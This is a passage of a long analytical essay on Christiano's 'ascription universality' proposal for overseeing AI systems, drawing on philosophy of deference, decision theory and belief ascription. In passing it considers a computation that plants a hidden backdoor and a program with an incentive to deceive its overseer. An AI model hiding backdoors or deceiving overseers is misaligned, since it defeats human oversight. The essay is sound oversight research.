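Passing one test does not establish dominance, because the definition covers every X and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. Suppose C starts with a routine that divides the number by 3, but a fault sometimes loses the result before C prints its answer. Someone looking only at this routine might ascribe to it the belief that 3 divides the number. An observer who learned of that belief would be almost sure the number was composite, whatever C printed. A would still report 0.80 if it used only C's printed answer, so to dominate C it must also use the routine's result.

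### From dominance to universality

Christiano says that a question-answering system A *epistemically dominates* a computation C, with respect to an observer 𝔼 and a language L, if the beliefs 𝔼ᴬ obtained by asking A questions in L dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C. He calls a family of question-answering systems A[·] *ascription universal*, with respect to 𝔼 and L, if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C.

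With the definition of dominance written out, this means that for every computation C, every reasonable ascription procedure, every bounded X and every nice Φ,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)],

where 𝔼ᴬ is the table obtained by asking A[C], and 𝔼ᶜ is the table that the procedure draws up for C. The word "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition.

Christiano considers two ways of fitting A to C. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so it is the same for any two computations of equal complexity. One might hope, for example, that a debate of *n* rounds dominates any fast computation with *n* − 1 rounds of alternation. Such a computation can settle questions of the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move ...?", where each round adds another move or reply.

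In the practical version, A[C] also receives C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate in which the debaters share the network's weights (the numbers it has learned) and activations (the numbers it computes for each input) throughout training.

Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. For example, he says in a comment that he hopes HCH with some advice and a computing budget of *kn* would dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of *n*, where *k* is a constant.

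### What follows when the observer is only one of many

The definition requires only that the observer believe A is better informed than C. Someone who relies on A might want it to actually be better informed, but Christiano argues that the observer's belief is enough for his purpose. Suppose C proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor that an attacker could use to take over the computer. If A[C] dominates C from our standpoint, we expect A[C] to know about the backdoor if it would work.

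A commenter asked whether "expect" means a probability above one half. Christiano replied that his claim was stronger than any fixed probability of failure. If C is doing something that A cannot detect, the observer should not treat this as evidence that something bad is about to happen. He accepted that C will sometimes succeed by luck, by making a true assumption that A considers silly. Someone who searched through enough computations might well find a lucky one. In that case, he suggested treating the whole search as C and requiring A to dominate it.

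Whether one set of beliefs dominates another depends on the observer. In Christiano's example, a debate judged by Paul may be universal from Paul's perspective, but a debate judged by Alice cannot be unless Paul believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users' interests reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano does not consider this a serious problem, since it happens with any product.

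The standpoint from which universality is judged matters more when the people inside HCH see only short or restricted questions, to keep them from behaving badly on strange ones. This restriction also removes know-how that a person can use only when reading something long. From the standpoint of somebody who has that know-how, the restricted HCH cannot be universal, even if the loss seems harmless. To call it universal, one would have to judge it from a less informed standpoint and then explain why anyone who knows more should accept the verdict.

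When a commenter pressed this point, Christiano imagined convincing someone that they would expect good results from an AI if they did not know much chemistry. He thought that person should be fairly happy with this, although the AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist would have predicted. But he would rather not need such a statement.

### A must know whatever the observer knows

Another commenter asked what happens if X is a number the observer has just thought up. No other reasoner could know it, so it seems no set of beliefs could dominate another.

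The objection is correct, and it applies to every fact the observer is certain of. Let X be 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. The observer's expectation of X is 1, so by the formula its expectation of A's probability must also be 1. A's probability cannot be more than 1, so the observer must be certain that it is exactly 1, meaning that A is also certain of the fact.

The commenter proposed replacing the formula with

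𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Here, once the observer has learned 𝔼¹'s estimate of X, nothing else it learns about the two tables may change its own estimate, which can differ from 𝔼¹'s. The private number is no longer a problem, because the observer already knows it and its estimate will not change.

Christiano replied with a counterexample. Let Y be 0 or 1, and suppose the observer knows which but 𝔼¹ does not. Let Z[0] and Z[1] be two quantities that 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² know but that the observer finds hard to estimate. Let X = Z[Y].

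Suppose two large numbers, labelled 0 and 1, are on a table, and the observer has secretly chosen number 1. Z[0] is 1 if number 0 is prime, and Z[1] is 1 if number 1 is prime, so X is 1 if the chosen number is prime. A and C have each worked out that number 0 is composite and number 1 is prime. A does not know which number the observer chose and gives each choice a probability of one half, so its estimate of X is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

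If the observer learns only that A's estimate is ½, it can infer that exactly one of the numbers is prime. It has no reason to favour either, so its own estimate is also ½. If it then learns that C is sure number 1 is prime, its estimate rises to 1. So the proposed condition fails, even though A knows everything C knows about the numbers.

A is also sure that number 1 is prime, so A's table contains the information that changes the observer's estimate. But A cannot use this to improve its own estimate of X without knowing which number the observer chose. So the repair works for the private number itself, but not for quantities that combine it with something A knows. Christiano said it would be nice to have a definition that relaxed the requirement while still getting at "the heart of the matter", but he did not offer one.

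### The observer must adopt A's view

The definition also requires the observer to put A's beliefs above its own. Let Φ be the information that A's estimate of X lies within a small distance *d* of some number *y*. Then:

1. By the definition, the observer's estimate of X given Φ equals its estimate of A's estimate given Φ.
2. Given Φ, A's estimate is within *d* of *y*.
3. So the observer's estimate of X is also within *d* of *y*.

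The argument doesn't depend on C or on the observer's earlier opinion of X. The observer must adopt A's estimate even if its own reasoning is unlike that of any computation A is supposed to oversee. An observer that was 90% confident of rain must drop to about 30% if it learns that A puts the chance at about 30%.

Christiano concedes that the definition is somewhat stronger than the original aim, which was only to say that A is better informed than C. He does not consider this a big defect, because he thinks universality implies that the observer trusts A anyway. The implication is plausible if the computations that A must dominate include some that reason as the observer does.

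The requirement is limited because Φ can describe only the two tables. For example, if a mathematician announces that she has found a factor of the number that A labeled prime, the definition does not cover what the observer should believe, since her announcement is not information about A's table or C's.

### Two programs can agree on everything and still differ

Whether the observer trusts a table depends on how it came about. Christiano notes that the observer might trust one computation but not another, even if both produce the same expectations.

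Two programs could both print "prime" for 113,327, one because it tested the number by division and the other because its author tossed a coin to decide the output. An observer who learns the first program's answer becomes almost certain that the number is prime, while one who learns only the second program's answer still assigns this a probability of 0.17. The same could be true of every entry in the programs' tables. The tables would then be identical, but only the first program's beliefs would dominate anything.

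Dominance is a relation between descriptions of beliefs. The observer starts with a description, such as "whatever this program computes", rather than the numbers themselves, and its trust depends on that description. So we cannot replace one description with another merely because both turn out to pick out the same table of numbers. This means A does not have to match a lucky guess, as in the example of the two programs that print opposite answers about P and NP.

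### Deference in philosophy

Philosophers had already studied rules for trusting another set of beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection, a principle about a person's own future opinions. If you suppose that tomorrow you will give rain a probability of 0.7, then on that supposition you should give it 0.7 today. Haim Gaifman extended the idea to other people in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (2016), first published in 1986. He defined an expert for you as someone whose probabilities you would adopt if you learned them. Spohn (2023) points out that this makes "trust the experts" true by definition.

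Christiano's formula is close to Reflection, except that the observer learns approximate facts about the expert's table and may also learn facts about a rival's.

The rival matters because you cannot simply average the probabilities of two experts. The philosopher Schwarz describes a result by J. Dmitri Gallow about two weather forecasters. You might want to adopt the first forecaster's probability of rain if you hear only hers, adopt the second's if you hear only his, and take the average if you hear both. Gallow proved that you cannot do all three unless you are sure that the forecasters will agree. Suppose the lowest probability either might give is 0.01, and you learn that the first has given it. If the second might have given a higher one, the average you would adopt after hearing him could be above 0.01 but not below it. Your probability now should therefore be above 0.01, which contradicts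 the plan to adopt hers.

Under dominance, the observer avoids the contradiction by always favouring A when it hears from both A and C. It can still trust C when it hears from C alone.

Experts who doubt themselves pose a harder problem for Reflection. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert *modest* if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert's. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that its own opinions are the right ones to follow. If you suppose that they are, you are then certain of the claim, so you cannot also adopt the expert's 0.7. Reflection therefore rules out deferring to anyone who might be modest.

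The dominance formula has a similar weakness. Suppose A's probability of rain is 0.7, but A is only 90% sure that its answer to the question about rain would lie between 0.69 and 0.71. Let X be 1 if A's answer lies in that range and 0 otherwise. An observer who learns that it does becomes certain that X is 1, while A's estimate of X is still 0.9. The equation fails, even though A may be excellent on every question about the weather. Any system that cannot fully predict its own answers risks failing in this way.

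The most popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their example there are two possibilities, and the expert gives whichever is true a probability of only 0.2. Someone who is undecided between the two can still satisfy New Reflection, because the expert would know which possibility was true if it learned that it was the expert, even though its actual opinion always favors the false one.

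They propose a principle called Total Trust. In the notation used here, it requires that

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

for every quantity X and every threshold *t*. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, your own estimate should also be at least *t*, but it need not equal the expert's. They prove that this is equivalent to always preferring to let the expert's opinions make your decisions. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. So accuracy, which Christiano had to give up as an entry-by-entry test, can serve as a standard if one requires it only in expectation.

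In another of their cases, you are undecided between two possibilities, *a* and *b*. The expert assigns probability 0.9 to *a* if *a* is true, and 0.8 to *b* if *b* is true. You would gladly let this expert decide for you, so Total Trust holds. But if you learn that the expert assigns 0.9 to *a*, you can infer that *a* is true, so your own probability becomes 1 and Christiano's equation fails. The post *Local Trust* shows that an expert can fail Reflection without being modest. Its forecaster, Alice, is overconfident when she claims to be 75% sure, but you would still do better to let her decide.

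Total Trust may be enough for the oversight problem, in which the agent takes whichever of two actions its overseer rates higher. Dorst and colleagues show that if you totally trust an expert and learn that its estimate of one quantity is at least as high as its estimate of another, your own estimates should have the same order. So if you totally trust the overseer, you should also expect the agent's choice to be at least as good as the alternative, even if you disagree with the overseer about how good each action is. But the definition of Total Trust doesn't include C. In the plagiarism case, an observer could totally trust the overseer until they learned what the agent knew about the book. Ruling this out would require the inequality in the definition to still hold after the observer learned anything they might learn about the beliefs ascribed to C.

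## Can a program's behaviour alone settle what it believes?

Testing whether A dominates C requires a table of C's beliefs, and a commenter under *Towards formalizing universality* doubted that one could be derived from C's outputs. The commenter was apparently Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, since he mentions having shown that one cannot in general deduce an agent's preferences from its outputs, "even with simplicity". He argued that anyone who interprets an imperfectly rational agent has to specify the irrationality by hand. The interpretation then determines what the agent believes, so the interpreter is "prescribing beliefs" rather than ascribing them. He saw Christiano's exceptions for Spanish speakers and liars as two examples of a much more general problem.

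### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Many methods assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, and these methods may infer that a person wanted the result of a mistake they keep making.

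Their set-up has three parts. A policy π assigns an action to every state the agent could be in. A reward function *R* gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. The observer knows π and looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = π. The observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so watching it for longer cannot help.

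Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy π, given a suitable planner (a function from reward functions to policies). One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. A program that plays excellent chess might therefore want to win, to lose, or to arrange its pieces in a pretty pattern, because for each of these goals some planner produces exactly the same moves.

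One would normally deal with such a result by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and they find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- (*p*_π, 0). The agent wants nothing, and its planner returns π regardless. The chess program moves by rote.
- (*p*_g, *R*_π). The reward is 1 for whatever action the agent in fact takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The chess program wants to make precisely the moves it makes, and is perfectly rational.
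- (−*p*_g, −*R*_π). The agent dislikes every action it takes, and its planner always picks the action it likes least.

The three absurd pairs are simple because the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair can be made to output any of them with a few more lines. Those lines apply the planner to the reward function, which gives π, and then build the absurd pair from π.

This assumes a programming language that can express those extra lines briefly. A language designed to favour the intended pair could represent it with the single character 0, while every other pair took pages to write. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, but in most ordinary ones the extra lines are little more than a loop and a comparison.

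A similar construction reverses any pair of a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. Let −*p* be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then does what *p* would do. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*. A chess program that tries to win but sometimes blunders can also be described as one that tries to lose, very badly. The second description adds only two minus signs, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first.

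Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. One of their examples is an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of a person's planner would have to include the size of the effect in every such case. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a description has to include judgments that the policy does not determine. The claim is plausible for human beings, and the reversed pair is a problem even if the claim is wrong.

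### The same argument for beliefs

We can apply the result to beliefs by fixing the goal and letting the beliefs vary. Suppose everyone agrees that the chess program's goal is to win. We then replace the reward function with a table of beliefs *B*, and the planner with a decision rule *d* that takes a table and returns a policy. The observer looks for a pair (*d*, *B*) such that *d*(*B*) = π.

As in the earlier proof, a decision rule that returns π whatever the table contains is compatible with every table, so any beliefs fit the program's moves. The absurd pairs have counterparts too. The program may have no opinions and move by rote. It may believe that each move it makes is the best available, and play whatever it believes is best. Or it may believe that each is the worst, and play whatever it believes is worst. In the second case, the "beliefs" only restate the moves and include nothing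 about pawns or tempi.

Beliefs are harder to reverse than rewards. Flipping the sign of a reward function always gives another reward function, but replacing every probability p with 1 − p can break the laws of probability. If a program gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6, the reversed table gives each face 5/6, and the six probabilities add up to 5 instead of 1. An interpreter who insists on coherent beliefs can reject that table.

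However, exchanging two possibilities keeps the table coherent. The post *Poker example* gives an example, which it credits to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice and Bob are playing the last round of a poker game. If Alice calls Bob's bet, she may think she has the better hand and want to make money, or think she has the worse hand and want to lose it. According to the post, even questioning her would not settle which is true.

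The claim about complexity transfers less well to programs, because the evidence for it concerns human judgements about human error. The natural reading of a program that tests numbers by division is that it believes a number is prime if it has found no factor. That reading is short, so simplicity might favour it over many others. But for an opaque program, nobody has an intended reading whose length they could measure.

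Beliefs, unlike goals, can also be true or false. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from what is. That comparison does not cover beliefs, since an interpreter can check each table against the facts and prefer the more accurate one. But this assumes that the program tends to be right, which its behaviour may not show.

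The commenter describes Christiano's method as roughly deducing beliefs from outputs, which is also too narrow. Christiano allows interpreters to look at parts of a program, and *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* points out that two algorithms with identical outputs can use different internal models. Looking inside a program can therefore reveal differences that don't show in its behaviour. But each part also has inputs and outputs, so the same theorem applies to a part if the interpreter explains what it does by giving it a goal and beliefs.

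### Probabilities and stakes

The interpreter can assume that the program is perfectly rational and always maximises expected value. This assumption rules out perverse planners, but the program's behaviour still does not determine its beliefs.

Imagine a program that trades two kinds of ticket. Each entitles the holder to a pitch for an ice cream van tomorrow, but one is valid only if it rains and the other only if it stays dry. The program always treats the two kinds as equally valuable. Here are two explanations:

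| | Rain ticket: probability × stake | Dry ticket: probability × stake |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and dry weather are equally likely | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Rain is likely | 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |

On the first explanation, the program expects to gain as much from a pitch in the rain as from one in dry weather. On the second, it thinks rain is four times as likely as dry weather but expects a dry pitch to be worth four times as much as a rainy one. A bundle of *x* rain tickets and *y* dry tickets is worth 5*x* + 5*y* to the program on both explanations, so its trades would be the same under either. They would also be the same for any probability of rain *q* strictly between 0 and 1, if the stakes were 5/*q* for rain and 5/(1 − *q*) for dry weather.

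Watching the program learn does not settle what it believes either. Suppose it sees a forecast that is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Its probability of rain rises to 0.75 if it began at 0.5, and to about 0.92 if it began at 0.8. In both cases the program now values a rain ticket three times as highly as a dry one.

This seems to contradict well-known results called *representation theorems*. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage listed conditions on an agent's preferences. One is that an agent who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. If the preferences meet all his conditions, exactly one probability function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. The utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

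The contradiction disappears because the theorem restricts which utilities are allowed. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the standard theorems use utilities that do not depend on the state of the world. A pitch must therefore be worth the same in rain as in sunshine, so only the explanation with probabilities of 0.5 remains. This restriction is a convention that nothing in the trades supports, and it gives the wrong probabilities for an agent whose stakes vary with the weather. Meacham and Weisberg add that people are arguably such agents.

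They also object that an agent can be represented as a maximiser of expected utility without being one, just as a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. In another of their cases, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants to endanger her, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem still ascribes to him the beliefs he had before the blow. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise says that these theorems do not show that the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief.

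The Holmes case has less force against Christiano, who does not assume that there is a fact about what a program really believes. The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a difficulty in 2000 that does not depend on that assumption. Suppose we replace each probability *p* with a score *b* = 9*p* + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. The scores do not obey the laws of probability. If the probability of rain is 0.5, rain and no rain each score 5.5, which adds up to 11, but a certainty scores 10. Yet an agent that subtracts 1 from each score, divides by 9 and then maximises expected utility makes the same choices as one that uses the probabilities directly. So its choices do not show that its degrees of belief are probabilities.

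This ambiguity seems milder than the one in the ticket case. Zynda's scores rank claims in the same order as the probabilities, and anyone can convert one into the other, as with two temperature scales. In the ticket case, the explanations differ on whether rain is more likely than not.

### Assuming that the program is reasonable

The philosopher David Lewis faced the same problem with people. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974) he imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes and wants. Lewis thought that common sense treats people as roughly maximising expected value, and that the right interpretation must fit this pattern. He later argued that too many interpretations fit the pattern for it to single out the right one.

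Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, illustrates the argument with three possible worlds that do not differ in anything Karl does or perceives. One interpretation gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. The total probability is 0.6 and the probability-weighted average value is 7 in both cases, so both interpretations predict the same choices from Karl, now and after any evidence he might receive. Yet Karl considers the third world the most likely of the three under the first interpretation and rules it out under the second.

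Elliott argues that representation theorems do not solve the interpreter's problem, because they start from a complete ranking of preferences, while Karl's actual choices reveal only which of his available options he likes best. The same problem arises with a program, even though anyone can run it on as many inputs as they like. Running a chess program a million times reveals only choices between chess moves, not choices between bets on the weather.

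Lewis's solution was to prefer interpretations that give Karl the attitudes we would consider reasonable for someone who had lived his life. The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a *principle of charity* for interpreting speakers whose words we do not yet understand. Under this principle, we assume that they are mostly right by our own standards and translate their words accordingly. Suppose a program prints 1 for primes and 0 for composites. We would then translate 1 as "prime", which makes the program always right, rather than as "composite", which makes it always wrong.

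These principles can work well between people. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Their theorem implies that people cannot have learned to do this from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone, so they must share further assumptions. Such assumptions are useful among people because people resemble one another, but they may not fit a program that reasons in ways no person would.

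Assuming that a program is rational is also not enough to settle what it believes. Both explanations of the ticket trades describe a perfectly rational program, so choosing between them requires a view about what such a program would value or consider likely. The assumption is also easy to protect from counterevidence. The post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* notes that Dennett's interpreter, who treats a system as rational, can still accommodate a lot of irrationality by working out which beliefs the system ought to have. For example, if a chess program repeatedly overlooks retreats by bishops, an interpreter can still call it rational by saying it believes bishops cannot retreat. But this explanation assumes that the program has that belief rather than a blind spot, which is what the interpreter was trying to find out.

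Lewis's appeal to a life also gives little guidance about a program that has only ever fitted labels to images. Elliott explains that Lewis identified beliefs by what a physical state typically does across a population. On this view, a person who behaved oddly could still have ordinary beliefs, because the same state works normally in others. A program found by search may have no such population, and without one nobody can tell which of its behaviours are typical and which are faults.

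The search kept the image labeller for its accurate labels, which is some reason to interpret it charitably, but only about what the search tested. The case for ascribing to it a belief that the picture shows a dog is therefore much stronger than the case for ascribing a belief about what the dog will do next. Charity can also mislead an overseer who suspects deception. If a program has an incentive to say false things, the translation that makes its statements true may hide what it knows.

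### Competing with every reasonable table

Christiano can reply that he does not need to solve Lewis's problem, because he considers every reasonable ascription instead of choosing the correct one. In the ticket case, A is tested against both the table that puts the chance of rain at 0.5 and the table that puts it at 0.8, but it need not agree with either. If A's estimate is 0.6, and the observer would still adopt it whatever they learned about the two tables, A passes both tests.

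Some alternative tables are no harder for A to dominate. Suppose one reading of Alice's play gives her 90% confidence that her hand is better, and the reversed reading gives her 10%. An observer who knows how the readings are related can calculate either figure from the other, so the second figure adds no information. If A dominates one of these tables, it also dominates the other.

Christiano can include a doubtful reading of C without acting on it, though A may then have to do more work. This is an advantage over inferring preferences, because a machine that acts on somebody's behalf has to choose a course of action, and a wrong guess about what they want can be very harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is a possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy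 could lose under any reward function.

But he cannot include every reading that fits C's behaviour, because every table fits it when paired with some decision rule. For example, one could credit a program that adds two numbers with the correct answer to every question in science and mathematics, and with a decision rule that ignores every answer except the sums. No behaviour would refute that description. An observer who knew that the table was correct would trust it over anything A said, unless A was also right about everything. Favouring simple readings is not a safe way to exclude bad ones either, since it favours pairs that describe the program as acting by rote or as wanting only to do what it does.

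Christiano does not have to choose one table, but he still has to say which tables count. His rule against ascriptions that do the difficult computation themselves is informal, so the commenter's complaint still applies to the word "reasonable". An interpreter who accepts that the chess program has opinions about pawns, but denies that the adding program has mastered science, is relying on a judgement that can't be derived from either program's behaviour.

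## Which far-fetched ascriptions do harm, and which make no difference?

No A could dominate an adding program if we could ascribe every truth of science to it. Ascribing opinions about God to the same program makes no difference to whether A dominates it. Both ascriptions are absurd and unrelated to addition, so absurdity is a poor guide to which ascriptions the definition must exclude.

Christiano requires A to dominate every table that a reasonable procedure produces for C. Counting another procedure as reasonable either makes this requirement harder to meet or leaves it unchanged. We can therefore judge a strange ascription before settling what "reasonable" means, by working out what A would have to do differently if the ascription counted.

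### An adding program with views on what pleases God

Christiano gave the example of opinions about God in his reply to the reader of *Towards formalizing universality* who had asked about the adding program. He wrote that the most natural definition would let a procedure ascribe any fixed beliefs at all. One could say that the program has beliefs about the rules of addition, about which operations will please God, or about which triples of numbers are beautiful. He argued that adding such beliefs does not make the program harder to dominate, and that only work by C that causes its beliefs to be accurate does so.

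He did not spell out the argument, but it follows from the formula for dominance. Suppose a procedure ascribes the same table F to every computation, and the observer knows what F contains. From any information Φ about A's table and F, the observer then learns something new only about A's table. So A dominates F as long as the observer would adopt A's estimates after learning any nice property of A's table alone. F adds no requirement, because Φ can depend on A's table alone, and so A must already meet that condition to dominate anything.

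For example, F might give a probability of 0.9 to the claim that God prefers even sums. The observer knew about the 0.9 from the start and saw no reason to believe it. If the observer trusts A and learns that A's probability is 0.5, it adopts 0.5.

An ascription can also be arbitrary and still depend on what the program does. Suppose an interpreter reads an even sum as the belief that it will rain tomorrow, and an odd sum as the belief that it will stay dry. An observer who knows this code learns only whether the sum was even from the program's "forecast". A already has to take account of the sum, since a belief about the sum is the first thing anyone would ascribe to the program, so the forecast doesn't make A's task any harder. This fits Christiano's remark that competing with crazier beliefs "will turn out to just be easier".

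The interpreter's code is harmless because the observer could apply it without help. But if translating the sum into a claim about the weather took a year of computing, the result might contain something the observer did not know and the program had not computed.

### The program that always answers "Yes"

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who explained the proposal a year after it appeared, gave the example of a program that answers "Yes" to every question, including whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Shah thinks it would be unreasonable to say that the program believes the theorem, because the hard work would lie in making the ascription, not in the program's computation.

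Most people would agree with him, but on Christiano's argument ascribing the belief does no harm. The program's table has a 1 beside every yes-or-no question, including both "Is the theorem true?" and "Is the theorem false?". An observer who knows how the program works learns nothing from its answer about Fermat. The observer will follow A instead, whether A has checked a proof or has not and gives the theorem a probability of 0.6.

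The case is slightly harder if the observer has not read the program. If it has heard twenty answers, and "Yes" happened to be right every time, it may begin to trust the program. But if the observer expects A to have read the code, it will still side with A when A assigns probability 0.3 to a claim that the program affirms, because A presumably had grounds for ignoring the "Yes". This expectation is reasonable in the practical version of the proposal, because A receives C as a hint.

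Tolerating the ascription has an advantage over banning it, because banning it would require explaining why "Yes" counts as a belief in the theorem when a proof checker prints it but not when this program does. Explaining that would be close to defining knowledge, which Christiano had set out to avoid. If the observer's distrust makes the ascription harmless, "reasonable" doesn't need to be defined to exclude it.

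### A fixed table that turns out to be right

Christiano's argument depends on the observer having no reason to expect the fixed beliefs to be true. He does not consider the case where Φ supplies a reason, but one can test it with an example.

Suppose a procedure ascribes to the adding program whatever beliefs are written in a file the observer has not read. Take a thousand yes-or-no questions whose answers the observer knows. A knows them too, because it must know whatever the observer knows. Let Φ be the information that, for each of these questions, the file and A both give the same answer a probability above 0.99. Φ seems nice, since it is simple to state and concerns finitely many entries.

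The observer now has to decide whether to trust the file's answer to another question, on which A is undecided. If the observer is certain that somebody filled the file by tossing coins, the thousand agreements were luck, however improbable, and the next entry is as likely to be wrong as right, so A can ignore the file.

Few observers would be that certain. Suppose this observer starts with a one-in-a-billion chance that an expert compiled the file and got everything right. An expert's file would agree with A on every question, and a coin-tosser's file would have an even chance of agreeing on each one, so each agreement doubles the odds in favour of the expert. After 30 agreements the odds are about even. After 40 they are about a thousand to one, and after a thousand the observer has practically no doubt that an expert compiled the file. The observer will then adopt the file's answer to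 the next question over A's, so A does not dominate the file.

So a fixed table is harmless if the observer already knows what is in it, or is sure that nothing made it accurate. This does not refute Christiano, because he was talking about arbitrary beliefs and an expert's file is not arbitrary. But one cannot tell from a procedure's wording whether it is harmless, because "Ascribe whatever is in the file" is the same instruction whether an expert wrote the file or coin flips determined its contents.

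Agreement with known facts is not always a reason for trust, either. Suppose somebody fills a million files by tossing coins and keeps one that is right about twenty known facts. About one file in a million would get all twenty right by chance, so an observer who knows how the file was chosen has no reason to rely on its next entry. The image labeller was also selected, but from among simple programs, and a simple program that has predicted well may continue to do so.

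The expert, not the adding program, did the work that made the table accurate. Christiano similarly objects to ascriptions in which the interpreter, rather than the computation, does the hard work.

### When the interpreter supplies the answer

A rule could take any computation C and any number, test whether the number is prime by dividing it by every possible factor, and credit C with believing the result. For the adding program, this rule produces a table of beliefs that is right about every prime.

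Suppose again that someone has picked an odd number near 113,327, and the observer thinks it is prime with probability 0.17. A is only slightly more powerful than an adding program, so it cannot do the divisions and also reports 0.17. The observer then learns that the table credited to the adding program gives a probability above 0.99. Because the observer knows how the rule works, it becomes almost certain that the number is prime. In the formula for dominance, the left side is now about 1 and the right side is still 0.17. A therefore fails to dominate the adding program, even though that program only adds.

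Giving A more resources does not solve the problem. A would match this rule if it had enough computing power for the three hundred or so divisions. But another rule could factor much larger numbers, or find the best move in a chess position by exploring every continuation, and ascribe the result to the adding program. A[C] is adjusted to the size of C, but a rule may use any amount of computation, whatever C is. If all such rules counted as reasonable, no family of question-answering systems could be ascription universal.

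The primality table and the opinions about God are equally unrelated to addition, but the observer has good reason to believe only the table. An ascription does harm when the observer would learn something from it that C did nothing to compute.

### Crediting a program with everything that follows from its beliefs

The primality rule is an obvious cheat, but other ascriptions that do just as much work seem harmless. For instance, it is natural to think that anyone who believes the premises of a valid argument is committed to its conclusion, so one might credit a program with believing every logical consequence of its beliefs.

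Imagine a program that prints the basic axioms of arithmetic, which fit on a page, and then stops. It seems fair to say that it believes the axioms. They imply that 113,327 is prime. They also imply which two primes multiply to RSA-2048, since multiplication would confirm the answer. If the program believes everything its axioms imply, it would "know" the factors of a number that cryptographers chose because its factors are so hard to find, and A would have to know them too.

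Philosophers and computer scientists use *logical omniscience* to mean believing every logical consequence of what one believes. Agents in the usual mathematical models of knowledge have this property, and one of these models is a serious method for ascribing knowledge to machines.

#### What a wire knows

Computer scientists use the method to analyse distributed systems, in which several machines or processes cooperate by exchanging messages. In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Fagin, Halpern and colleagues apply it to people, robots and computer components, and consider it useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires".

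At any moment, each process is in some *local state*, which contains all the information the process has. A *run* is one possible history of the whole system, and a *point* (*r*, *m*) is the moment *m* in the run *r*. Two points are indistinguishable to a process if its local state is the same at both. The definition of knowledge is then:

Process *i* knows φ at (*r*, *m*) if φ is true at every point (*r*′, *m*′) that *i* cannot distinguish from (*r*, *m*).

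Suppose that, in every possible history of a heating system, a certain wire carries a high voltage only when a valve is open. Whenever the voltage is high, the valve is open at every point the wire "cannot distinguish" from the present one, so the wire counts as knowing that the valve is open.

This is a sensible thing to say about a heating system, but under the definition the wire also knows every mathematical truth. For example, 113,327 is prime at every point of every run. It is therefore prime at every point the wire cannot distinguish from the present one, which is all the definition requires for the wire to know it. The same holds for every process, whatever its local state and even if it has no axioms.

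A process also knows the consequences of what it knows. If it knows φ, then φ is true at every point it cannot distinguish from the present one. If φ implies ψ, then ψ is also true at those points, so the process knows ψ.

None of this troubled the people who used the definition. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, describe the notion as external and based on information. A designer ascribes knowledge to a process without assuming that the process could compute it or answer questions about it. If someone wants to know whether a valve is open, it makes no difference whether the definition also ascribes knowledge of number theory to a wire.

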